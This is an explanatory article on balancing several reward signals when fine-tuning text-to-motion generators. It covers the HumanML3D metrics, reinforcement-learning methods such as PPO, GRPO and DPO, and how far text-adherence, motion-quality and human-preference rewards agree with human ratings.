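# Balancing several reward signals when fine-tuning generative models, with text-to-motion generation as the main case

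## What is a text-to-motion generator, and why fine-tune it with several rewards?

A text-to-motion generator takes a description such as "a person walks diagonally two steps to the right" and produces a sequence of 3D body poses, which an animator can apply to a character in a game or film. The older method, motion capture, involves recording an actor in a studio and is expensive. Researchers first train these generators to imitate recordings that come with written descriptions. Some then fine-tune them with reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces motions, a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring motions more likely. One reward rarely covers everything that can go wrong with a motion, but two or three rewards may conflict.

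A generator can fail on the diagonal walk in several ways. The figure may walk straight ahead or take four steps, which is the wrong action even if it looks lifelike. It may take two steps to the right, but with the foot that should stay planted sliding across the floor. Or the direction may be right and the feet may hold, but the torso stays rigid and the weight never shifts from leg to leg, so most people would prefer a different clip if they saw the two side by side. *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested a prompt of this kind on three earlier generators and reports that none of them produced the diagonal steps. It fine-tunes for three goals that roughly match these failures: text adherence (whether the motion does what the prompt says), motion quality (whether it is smooth, physically plausible and close to recorded movement) and human preference. Motion quality and human preference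 overlap, since viewers also dislike sliding feet.

A prompt also has no single right answer. Tevet, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Human Motion Diffusion Model*, give the example of "kick", which could mean a soccer kick or a karate kick. So a generator has to represent a probability distribution over motions. Reinforcement learning adjusts that distribution, and in this setting the generator is called the policy.

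### How the generators work

A motion is a table of numbers with one row per frame. The most common format, from *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2022), has 20 frames per second and 263 numbers per frame for a skeleton of 22 joints. These numbers give the speed at which the body turns and travels over the ground, the height of the pelvis, the position, velocity and rotation of the joints, and four yes-or-no flags for whether the heels and toes touch the floor. Five seconds of walking take 26,300 numbers. Tencent's *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) drops the velocities and contact flags and uses 201 numbers per frame, and some generators output only joint coordinates. A reward model (a trained network that computes a reward) normally accepts only one of these formats, so it does not work with a generator that uses another.

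Two kinds of generator dominate. One writes a motion token by token, much as a language model writes text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *T2M-GPT*, built the version that much of the later reinforcement learning work starts from. It has two parts. A VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) learns to compress motion and rebuild it: an encoder turns every four frames into one vector, the nearest of 512 stored vectors takes that vector's place, and a decoder reconstructs the frames. The 512 stored vectors form the codebook. A clip of nearly ten seconds shrinks to 49 whole numbers. A transformer, the network architecture behind language models, then learns to predict the next code from the sentence and the codes so far, with a special End code for stopping. The probability of a whole motion $S$ given a text $c$ is the product of the individual predictions:

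$$p(S\mid c)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid c, s_{<i})$$

Training pushes up the logarithm of this number for the recorded motions.

The other kind of generator starts from noise. Tevet and colleagues trained their diffusion model by adding random noise to recorded motions and teaching a network to recover the clean ones. To generate a motion, the model starts with pure noise, predicts a clean motion, adds back slightly less noise than before, and repeats this for 1,000 steps. Flow matching is a similar method. It draws a straight line from a noise sample $x_0$ to a recorded motion $x_1$, so that $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$ along the line. To generate a motion, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities. *HY-Motion 1.0* uses flow matching and has about a billion parameters.

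The difference between the two kinds matters for reinforcement learning because the exact probability of a motion is easy to compute for a token-by-token model but hard for a diffusion model. In a token-by-token model, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, whereas a diffusion model reaches its output through many small steps. Diffusion models also usually need the length of the motion in advance, while a token-by-token model stops when it produces the End code.

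### HumanML3D and its two standard scores

Almost all of this research still reports results on HumanML3D, the dataset that Guo and colleagues released with their pose format. They took motion capture clips from two existing collections, AMASS and HumanAct12, and paid English-speaking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe them. Each clip has three descriptions from different people, each at least five words long. The dataset contains 14,616 motions and 44,970 descriptions, with 28.59 hours of movement in clips of two to ten seconds. It is small compared with image or text datasets, and newer motion training sets are much larger (Tencent's has over 3,000 hours).

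Both of its main scores depend on a pair of encoders that Guo and colleagues trained to map a motion and its description to nearby points in a shared space. R-Precision measures how well generated motions match their prompts. For each generated motion, the evaluator ranks the motion's prompt and 31 random descriptions of other motions by their distance from the motion in this space. Top-1 R-Precision is the share of motions whose own prompt ranks first. Random guessing would give 1/32, or about 0.03.

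FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures motion quality. It compares the features of a whole set of generated motions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, against those of real ones, with $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big)$$

The table gives HumanML3D scores (lower is better) for generators trained without reinforcement learning. The newest generator, from *Back to Raw Motion* (Chen, Do and Kim, 2026), produces poses directly, without an intermediate compressed code.

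| Motions from | Type | Top-1 R-Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 0.511 | 0.002 |
| Guo and colleagues | variational autoencoder | 0.455 | 1.087 |
| Tevet and colleagues | diffusion | 0.320 | 0.544 |
| Zhang and colleagues | token by token | 0.491 | 0.116 |
| Chen and colleagues | diffusion on raw poses | 0.615 | 0.032 |

The top-left number is surprising because Guo and colleagues expected the score of real motion to be an upper limit for every method, and the newest generator scores well above it. The encoders place the generator's motions closer to the prompts than they place the recordings that people were describing, which doesn't mean the generated motions are more realistic than real ones. Perhaps the generator produces a textbook version of each action, while real recordings are messier than their captions. Either way, R-Precision is computed with a trained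 network, so a high value is only as reliable as that network.

FID evaluates a set of motions as a whole, so it cannot serve as a reward, which has to score each motion individually. Liu and colleagues add that FID captures foot sliding and visual artefacts poorly, citing experiments in which a better FID did not correspond to better human ratings.

### Why imitating recordings is not enough

A generator trained on recordings learns to make probable motions, which are not always good. If the training data contain sliding feet, a model that fits the data perfectly will produce sliding feet just as often. Tencent's team trained *HY-Motion 1.0* on 3,000 hours of motion data, much of it estimated by software from ordinary video. After the first round of training, the model produced jitter and foot sliding and often confused the left hand with the right. Further training on 400 hours of carefully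 selected data removed most of these errors. The team still added reinforcement learning afterwards, because a statistically likely motion can have physical flaws or fit the text only loosely.

Text adherence suffers because a motion's log-likelihood is a sum over its codes, and each code counts the same. A code that sends the figure left instead of right adds no more to the loss than an equally improbable code for some detail of the wrist, though a reader of the prompt would care far more about the direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on only a tenth of HumanML3D, it could still generate good-looking motion, but the motion no longer matched the text.

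Token-by-token models also face a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each code from a correct history, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier codes, including any mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the history with random codes during training, Top-1 R-Precision rose from 0.417 to 0.491. Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch more directly because it trains the model on motions it generated itself.

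HumanML3D has no record of human preference, because its annotators described clips and did not compare them. Copying its recordings may also not produce the motions people like best. When Tevet and colleagues showed 31 users a generated motion next to a real one for the same prompt, the users picked the generated motion 42.3% of the time, though some of those picks were surely guesses between two similar clips (random guessing would give 50%).

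Several rewards are useful because optimizing for one goal can worsen another. Chen and colleagues show this with an extra training loss rather than reinforcement learning. Their loss pulls each predicted motion towards its caption, and they apply it only in the early, noisy steps of generation. When they applied it at every step, Top-1 R-Precision rose from 0.615 to 0.620, while FID worsened from 0.028 to 0.049 under a second set of evaluation encoders. FID barely moved under the standard encoders, so the size of the trade-off depends on which encoders are used. On KIT-ML, a smaller dataset, the same change raised R-Precision and worsened FID under the standard encoders too.

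The choice of data can have a similar effect. Tencent's team compared two versions of a mid-sized model, one trained only on the 400 clean hours and the other trained first on all 3,000. On a five-point scale, human raters scored the clean-data model slightly lower for following instructions (3.05 against 3.20) but slightly higher for motion quality (3.31 against 3.26).

### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

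Fine-tuning starts from a generator that has already learned from recordings. Researchers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and then run a loop:

1. The policy generates one or more motions for a prompt.
2. One or more reward functions score each motion.
3. The training program compares each score with what it expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
4. An update makes motions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.
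5. A penalty holds the policy near the reference model, and the loop begins again.

The penalty is there because rewards are imperfect, and a policy that is free to go anywhere tends to find motions that score well and look bad. Written as one objective, the loop tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

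Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $r$ the reward and $c$ the prompt. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over motions drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In practice Liu and colleagues subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each motion. If a motion is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 0.69, and with $\beta=0.1$ its reward falls by 0.069.

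The number $\beta$ matters a great deal. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

If two motions were equally likely before fine-tuning and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the scale of a reward affects how strongly fine-tuning favors high-reward motions. According to the formula, fine-tuning reweights motions the generator could already produce, so a motion with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

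Researchers have several ways of carrying out the update, and four of them come up again and again.

Liu and colleagues use PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current state, which for a token-by-token generator means the prompt and the codes so far. The advantage of a choice is the reward that followed minus the critic's estimate. PPO also limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between the new and old probability of a choice, so that nothing is gained by moving the ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). With $\epsilon=0.2$, making a good choice more than 20% likelier than before brings no further gain.

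*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for language models. GRPO does without the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself. The policy produces a group of samples for the same prompt, and each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four motions with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same advantages, so GRPO can magnify differences that are only noise in the reward model. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for language models. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, practitioners usually draw many more samples per prompt than they would with PPO,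 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Tencent's team used Flow-GRPO, a variant for flow matching that treats each step from noise towards motion as a choice with its own probability.

Back-propagation through a differentiable reward avoids trial and error. If the reward model is a neural network, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the motion would raise its score, and the chain rule carries that signal back to the generator's parameters. This suits diffusion models, whose outputs are continuous. Token-by-token models need workarounds because they choose from discrete codes, which can't be changed slightly. *MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual approach has to keep every denoising step in memory, and that the signal fades almost to nothing before it reaches the early, noisy steps, which settle the overall shape of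 the motion. *MotionRFT* instead stops the signal from passing between steps and gives each step its own reward, which saved up to 15.22 GB of memory over an earlier method, DRaFT.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It learns from pairs of motions for the same prompt in which people have marked a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$, and it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)$$

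where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, fine-tuning should raise the probability of the winner, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the loser. The expression is not arbitrary. Solving the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every motion with that prompt, so DPO is fitting a reward without ever writing it down. For *HY-Motion 1.0*, people annotated 40,000 pairs, and the team kept the 9,228 with a distinct winner. The judges weighed instruction following and visual plausibility together, in one verdict. That makes DPO simple to apply to several goals, but the balance between the goals then sits inside the judges' heads, where nobody can adjust it.

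### When two rewards disagree

PPO, GRPO and back-propagation all need one number per motion in the end. With one reward that is no problem, since for any two motions either one scores higher or they tie. With two rewards it may be impossible to rank them. Suppose the policy generates three versions of the diagonal walk, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 for text adherence and for motion quality:

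| Motion | Text adherence | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 |

B scores higher than C on both rewards, so nobody who trusts the scores could prefer C. One motion dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. Here, B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, because A follows the prompt more closely and B moves better. The Pareto front is the set of options that no available option dominates, which in this case is A and B.

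The front depends on which motions are available. If the policy produced a fourth motion with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, that motion would dominate all the others and be the only one on the front. So a motion may be on the front of a small batch only because the others were poor. Dominance also doesn't determine whether A or B is better. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much motion quality to give up for a given gain in text adherence.

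## What does each reward measure, and how does human perception enter it?

The scores for motions A, B and C are made up. In a real fine-tuning run, programs compute the scores, and each score measures something narrower than its name suggests, so balancing them requires knowing what each one leaves out. A text-adherence score usually measures how close two lists of numbers are. A motion-quality score may measure how far a planted foot slips. A human-preference score is a neural network's estimate of which clip an earlier group of people would have picked.

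### Text adherence

The usual text-adherence reward relies on a pair of encoders like the one behind R-Precision, which turn a text and a motion into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Researchers train the two encoders together with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The encoders of Guo and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}=y\,\lVert f_{\text{text}}-f_{\text{motion}}\rVert^2+(1-y)\,\max\big(0,\;d-\lVert f_{\text{text}}-f_{\text{motion}}\rVert\big)^2$$

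where $f$ stands for an embedding, $y$ is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatch, and $d$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 10, a mismatched pair at distance 4 adds 36 to the loss. A mismatched pair at distance 12 adds nothing, because it is already far enough apart.

A newer loss, InfoNCE, turns each text's similarities to all the motions in a batch into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right motion. A temperature controls how much small differences in similarity count. For example, if the right motion has a similarity of 0.8, the only other motion has 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1, the right motion gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13.

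Once the encoders are ready, the closeness of the two embeddings can serve as a reward. Liu and colleagues use the negative squared distance,

$$r_{\text{text}}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\lVert f_{\text{text},i}-f_{\text{motion},i}\rVert^2$$

summed over two pairs of encoders, one trained with each of these losses. The weights $\lambda_i$ bring the two distances to a similar size. A perfect match scores 0 and everything else is negative. Tan and colleagues use cosine similarity instead, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are. If all vectors have length 1, the two rewards rank motions identically, because the squared distance is then $2-2\cos$, so that a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4. *HY-Motion 1.0* also takes its text reward from a retrieval model of this kind, which Tencent's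 team trained for the purpose.

The encoders are useful but far from perfect. Tan and colleagues tested how often an encoder pair ranks the right motion first among 32 candidates for a description. The rate was 52.5% for the encoders of Guo and colleagues and 67.7% for Tan and colleagues' own. Some failures occur because several of the 32 motions may fit a description such as "a person walks forward", but others are real errors. Most mismatched pairs in training are easy to recognize, such as a cartwheel paired with a caption about waving, so the encoders learn little about distinguishing a left turn from a right turn.

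Tan and colleagues try to fix this by training on the encoder's mistakes. When a caption's recording is missing from the top results, they create a new training pair with the recording as the winner and the highest-scoring wrong motion as the loser. On HumanML3D, this slightly raised the share of recordings in the top three, from 87.44% to 88.66%. A drawback is that the "wrong" motion may also fit the caption.

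An embedding also squeezes a whole motion into one vector, which makes it a poor tool for counting jumps. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AToM*, looked for individual events instead, using GPT-4Vision, a model from OpenAI that takes both images and text. They took 3,500 descriptions of events from HumanML3D and had GPT-4 join them into 5,276 prompts. MotionGPT, a token-by-token generator, produced six to ten motions for each prompt. GPT-4Vision then received every eighth frame of the rendered motion, together with the prompt and one of three scoring rules:

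| Aspect | Prompt contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 2–5 events | 5 if all appear, 0 if any is missing or incomplete |
| Order | 3 events | 5 if all appear in order, 4 if all appear in the wrong order, 3, 2 or 1 if one, two or all three are missing |
| Frequency | 1 event, repeated | 3 if motion and count are right, 2 if only the motion is right, 1 if the motion is wrong |

The rules themselves reflect judgements about which errors are worse. The order rule deducts only one point for doing everything in the wrong order, but two for leaving out one event.

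Han and colleagues turned GPT-4Vision's scores into 80,000 preference pairs before training, then fine-tuned MotionGPT on them with IPO, a variant of DPO that overfits less. GPT-4Vision did not score motions during training. In a study with 50 participants and 250 comparisons per aspect, people preferred the fine-tuned model 84.4% of the time for integrity, 74.4% for order and 70.0% for frequency. Yet Top-1 R-Precision hardly changed, staying at 0.160 on the integrity prompts and going from 0.193 to 0.199 on the order prompts and from 0.182 to 0.183 on the frequency prompts. It seems more likely that the encoders behind R-Precision are barely sensitive to a missing event. Viewers may have been responding partly to something other than the events, but they were judging these aspects specifically.

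GPT-4Vision receives only every eighth frame, which at 20 frames per second means one picture every 0.4 seconds. That is enough to count jumps but not to detect a trembling foot. *IRG-MotionLLM* (2025) instead uses a language model that reads motion directly, and derives the score from the probability of phrases such as "perfectly aligns" in the model's written assessment. Fine-tuning on 3,600 pairs labelled this way, with the AToM prompts, also improved the baseline generator.

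### Three designs for a motion-quality reward

Liu and colleagues measure quality as closeness to the recording that goes with the prompt in the dataset:

$$r_{\text{quality}}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\lVert f_{\text{recorded},i}-f_{\text{generated},i}\rVert^2$$

This reward works like the text reward, but it compares the generated motion's embedding with that of a recorded motion instead of the text. It is easy to compute and more forgiving than a joint-by-joint comparison, since a walk that starts half a second late can still have an embedding close to that of the recorded walk. But if the recording for "kick" is a karate kick, a flawless soccer kick scores lower because it differs from the recording. The reward also needs a recording for every prompt, so it can't be used with newly written prompts like those in AToM. And because the encoders were trained to match motions with captions, their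 embeddings may not preserve details that captions rarely mention, such as a slipping foot.

Hand-written penalties address the slipping foot directly. *PhysDiff* (2022) gives simple definitions of three common faults. Ground penetration is the distance from the floor to the lowest point of the body below it, and floating is the distance from the floor to the lowest point of the body above it. Foot sliding is the average horizontal movement of a foot that touches the ground in two consecutive frames. *Re$^2$MoGen* (2026) turns the same three faults into rewards. Its sliding reward for a motion of $L$ frames is

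$$r_{\text{slide}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp\big(-\lVert(p^{\,i}_{\text{foot}}-p^{\,i-1}_{\text{foot}})\,c^{\,i}c^{\,i-1}\rVert\big)$$

where $p_{\text{foot}}$ is the position of the foot and $c$ is 1 if the foot touches the floor and 0 if not. When the foot is in the air in either frame, the movement is multiplied by zero and the frame gets the full score of 1. When a planted foot moves, the score falls below 1.

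If positions are in metres, a foot that slips two centimetres per frame, or 40 centimetres per second at 20 frames per second, still scores $e^{-0.02}$, or 0.98. Good and bad motions therefore get similar scores, and the difference will have little effect next to a larger reward unless something rescales it. The formula also relies on the contact labels, which the generator itself produces in the HumanML3D format, so a sliding foot wrongly labelled as being in the air would escape the penalty.

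The stated purpose of the floating reward in *Re$^2$MoGen* is to penalise floating when the feet should be on the ground. But the formula lowers the score in every frame where the whole body is above the floor, so it also penalises every jump.

Penalties like these measure only the faults someone thought to specify, so they miss a twisted arm or a stiff torso. A figure that stands still also satisfies them. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026), which fine-tunes a dance generator with physics-based rewards, found that such rewards often led to frozen poses, since a static pose breaks no physical rule. It added a reward for movement to counter this. *HY-Motion 1.0* penalises foot sliding and root drift (unwanted movement of the body's central joint) but combines these penalties with its text reward, which should discourage standing still for most prompts.

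Tan and colleagues use a third design, a classifier that separates real motions from generated ones. They trained it on real recordings and on fake motions from two existing models, MLD and ACMDM. Its output, the authenticity score, rises as a motion looks more like a recording. Unlike the distance reward, the classifier gives a high score to any realistic kick, and it can also detect faults that the hand-written penalties don't cover.

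The classifier reached an accuracy above 91% and an F1 score above 95% (F1 combines how many members of a class the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class). These scores are less impressive than they sound, because an accuracy near 91% can go with an F1 above 95% only if one class makes up at least three-quarters of the test clips. Always naming that class would then be right at least 75% of the time. The classifier also learned from the flaws of only two generators, and others may have different flaws. It counts a motion as "real" if it resembles the recordings, including any sliding feet in them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model can't fully determine whether a motion is physically possible, for instance for a humanoid robot.

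### How well automatic scores track human ratings

None of the rewards so far uses human judgments of motions, apart from the written captions. In *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested how well the standard scores agree with human ratings. For each of 280 prompts, they took one recorded motion and one output from each of four generators, giving 1,400 motions in total. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each motion from 0 to 4 for naturalness and faithfulness to the prompt. Voas and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the automatic scores, both motion by motion and as averages per generator.

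| Score | Faithfulness, per generator | Naturalness, per generator | Faithfulness, per motion | Naturalness, per motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Precision (higher is better) | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| FID (lower is better) | −0.714 | −0.269 | – | – |
| Text–motion distance (lower is better) | −0.212 | −0.299 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Joint distance to recording (lower is better) | −0.120 | −0.227 | −0.208 | −0.245 |

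R-Precision ranks whole generators fairly well, though chance may play a large part with only five sources of motion, counting the recordings. It is almost useless for single motions, partly because it can only be 0 or 1 for each one.

That caveat doesn't apply to the text–motion distance, and reinforcement learning needs scores for single motions. The distance comes from the encoders of Guo and colleagues, and apart from the squaring it is one of the two terms in Liu and colleagues' text reward. Its correlation with faithfulness is 0.025, which is practically zero and has the wrong sign. This is a serious reason to doubt encoder-based rewards, but it isn't conclusive. Voas and colleagues pooled motions from many prompts, and some prompts may lie closer to all motions than others do. The distance could be more informative when fine-tuning compares motions for the same prompt. Newer encoders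 are also better at retrieval.

*DiMo* (2026) similarly reports that human raters matched recorded motions to the text more readily than they did the outputs of two generators, although the recordings had the lowest R-Precision.

Voas and colleagues also built their own score, MoBERT, a network that takes a text and a motion and predicts whether they match. Its scores for individual motions correlated with human ratings of faithfulness at 0.488. After they fitted a small regression on the human ratings, the correlation rose to 0.624 for faithfulness and 0.528 for naturalness on motions left out of the fit. Using only about 1,260 rated motions therefore helped a good deal, at least for motions from the same generators.

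### Learning a reward from people's choices

Ratings have a drawback, which is that one person's 3 may be another's 2. Most human-preference models therefore learn from choices between motions, using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every motion $x$ has a hidden score $C(x)$ and that the chance of people preferring motion $x_w$ to motion $x_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(x_w\text{ beats }x_l)=\sigma\big(C(x_w)-C(x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

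Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(C(x_w)-C(x_l)\big)$$

Suppose people preferred the first of two clips. If the network scores that clip 2.0 and the other 1.0, the predicted probability of their choice is $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The DPO loss has the same form, with log-probability ratios in place of the scores.

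Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

The main model of this kind for human motion is MotionCritic, which Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*. Its training data, MotionPercept, consists of choices among generated clips. Some clips came from versions of Tevet and colleagues' diffusion model that take an action label instead of a sentence. The labels covered 12 everyday actions, such as walking and drinking, from the HumanAct12 dataset and 40 exercises from the UESTC dataset. Other clips came from FLAME, a text-to-motion diffusion model, with prompts from HumanML3D. Each question showed four 2.5-second clips (60 frames at 24 frames per second) for the same label or prompt.

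An annotation company recruited ten ordinary adults, five men and five women. They chose the best of the four clips when the clips came from the model of Tevet and colleagues, and the worst when they came from FLAME. They could also answer "all good" or "all bad". The guidelines listed flaws to reject, including jerky movement, limbs passing through the body, impossible joint angles and bodies that drift instead of walking. The annotators did not see the prompt. An expert checked a tenth of every batch, and the annotators redid any batch where fewer than 90% of the checked answers matched the expert's.

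The ten annotators answered 18,260 questions about 73,040 motions and declined to choose only 2.29% of the time. To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues gave 312 of the questions to all ten. They were unanimous on 82.37% of those questions, and any two annotators agreed about 90% of the time. Agreement was perhaps this high because the task depended more on spotting defects than on taste.

MotionCritic was trained only on human choices among clips from Tevet and colleagues' model. Each choice of the best of four clips yields three pairs, one for the winner against each other clip, for a total of 52,563. Wang and colleagues used 46,740 pairs for training and 5,823 for testing. They checked how often MotionCritic and other measures agreed with the human choice, and repeated the test on 804 FLAME motions that a different person had judged.

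| Measure | Agreement, Tevet and colleagues' model | Agreement, FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Joint distance to a recording | 62.73% | 58.37% |
| Feet below the floor | 53.61% | 55.56% |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 65.48% | 65.84% |
| Contact between person and ground | 71.78% | 69.82% |
| MoBERT | 49.40% | 52.40% |
| MotionCritic | 85.07% | 81.43% |

The hand-written measures do better than chance, but each covers only part of what people notice. A check on ground contact, for example, can't detect a twisted arm. MoBERT did no better than chance, although it had correlated well with ratings in its own study. A learned score that works on one set of motions can fail on another, which is a reason for caution about MotionCritic too. Its 81.43% accuracy on FLAME is reassuring, since none of its training motions came from FLAME. In a stricter test, Wang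 and colleagues retrained it so that no annotator's answers appeared in both the training and test sets, and its accuracy on the first set of motions fell to 80.13%.

Accuracy also varied by action, from 94.2% for walking to 78.3% for eating. Most mistakes involved pairs with close scores. The best combination of MotionCritic with the hand-written measures raised accuracy only from 84.96% to 85.17% on the same split, so MotionCritic seems to capture most of what they measure already.

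In the same dataset, users compared 120 pairs, each with a real HumanAct12 recording and a generated motion for the same action. They preferred the generated motion in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in 15.8%, and saw no clear difference in the rest. HumanML3D includes HumanAct12 motions, so a quality reward based on distance to the recording can penalise a generator for producing motions that people prefer to the recording.

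Wang and colleagues then used MotionCritic as a reward to fine-tune Tevet and colleagues' model, which had already had 350,000 steps of ordinary training on HumanAct12. Each of the 800 fine-tuning steps began with a normal training update on recorded data. The model then denoised a motion up to a random intermediate step and predicted the clean result in one jump. MotionCritic scored this prediction, and the score was back-propagated to adjust the model. A penalty discouraged large changes from the previous iteration's output.

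| Fine-tuning step | MotionCritic score | FID | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 2.35 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Action accuracy is the share of motions that a classifier recognises as the requested action. Up to step 600 of fine-tuning, the MotionCritic score rose with little harm to other measures. After that, the motions became less recognisable as the requested action. Five volunteers who had not worked on the dataset compared motions from different stages, and their ratings kept improving as fine-tuning went on. But like MotionCritic, the volunteers didn't see which action had been requested, so the study could not have detected this problem.

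The team also had to cap the reward at 12, roughly the highest score that recorded motions reach. Without the cap, fine-tuning drove up the scores of a few motions, and overall quality got worse.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

In *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, by contrast, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed their labellers the prompt. Six graduate students in computer science compared pairs of motions from MotionGPT, picked the one that fitted the prompt better and recorded how much better it was. The dataset has 3,528 pairs, but the students skipped 1,312 because both motions had failed, which leaves 2,216 with a preference. Of those, 996 are labelled "much better". On a sample of 50 pairs, the labellers agreed 84% of the time.

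This was too little data for a good reward model. The training loss fell towards zero while the loss on unseen pairs rose, a sign that the network was memorising. When Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned MotionGPT with reinforcement learning on this reward, the policy drifted towards codes that were very unlikely under the reference model, and the reward rose sharply without a matching gain in quality. Top-1 R-Precision rose from 0.405 to 0.415, while DPO, which skips the reward model, reached 0.426. The labellers also preferred DPO's motions to those of the original model. FID worsened with both methods, from 0.178 to about 0.22.

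At least for DPO, collecting pairs with a clear preference may help more than collecting more pairs of the same kind. DPO still reached 0.422 with only 20% of the pairs, and most of the gain came from pairs marked "much better".

Both datasets record human preferences, but those in MotionPercept are about how a body moves, while those collected by Sheng and colleagues are mainly about whether the motion fits the text. A reward trained on their data would overlap heavily with a text-adherence reward, so adding it to an encoder-based reward would count text adherence twice.

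### One encoder for three rewards

MotionReward, the reward model in *MotionRFT*, scores these aspects separately with one network. Tan and colleagues first train a shared motion encoder and a text encoder, which together supply the text-match score. They then freeze this network and add two small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, each with its own output head. They train one adapter and head on human preferences from MotionPercept with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other pair to classify motions as real or generated.

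The shared encoder accepts poses as the 263 numbers of HumanML3D, plain joint coordinates, or joint rotations. A small input layer for each format converts the poses to a common form, and training pulls together the embeddings of the same motion in different formats. One reward model can therefore serve generators that previously each needed their own.

MotionReward agreed with the human choice 86.09% of the time in the HumanML3D format, against 85.08% for a version of MotionCritic that Tan and colleagues retrained on the same format. The gap is 1.34 points for joint coordinates and 1.27 for rotations, so the improvement is consistent but small. One percentage point of MotionPercept's 5,823 test pairs is about 58 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because three come from each question. MotionReward's practical advantage is that one model covers all three formats and all three rewards,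 which makes it convenient for fine-tuning with a weighted sum.

Sharing an encoder may make the three heads err on the same motions more often than three separate networks would. If the encoder drops some detail of a motion, a head cannot use that detail unless its adapter recovers it.

### What "prior knowledge" of human perception means

Liu and colleagues describe their preference reward as prior knowledge of human perception. The reward is the score from MotionCritic, a fixed function that assigns a number to each motion. MotionCritic had already been trained on the judgements of ten annotators, who compared short clips from other generators. Liu and colleagues collected no new judgements for fine-tuning.

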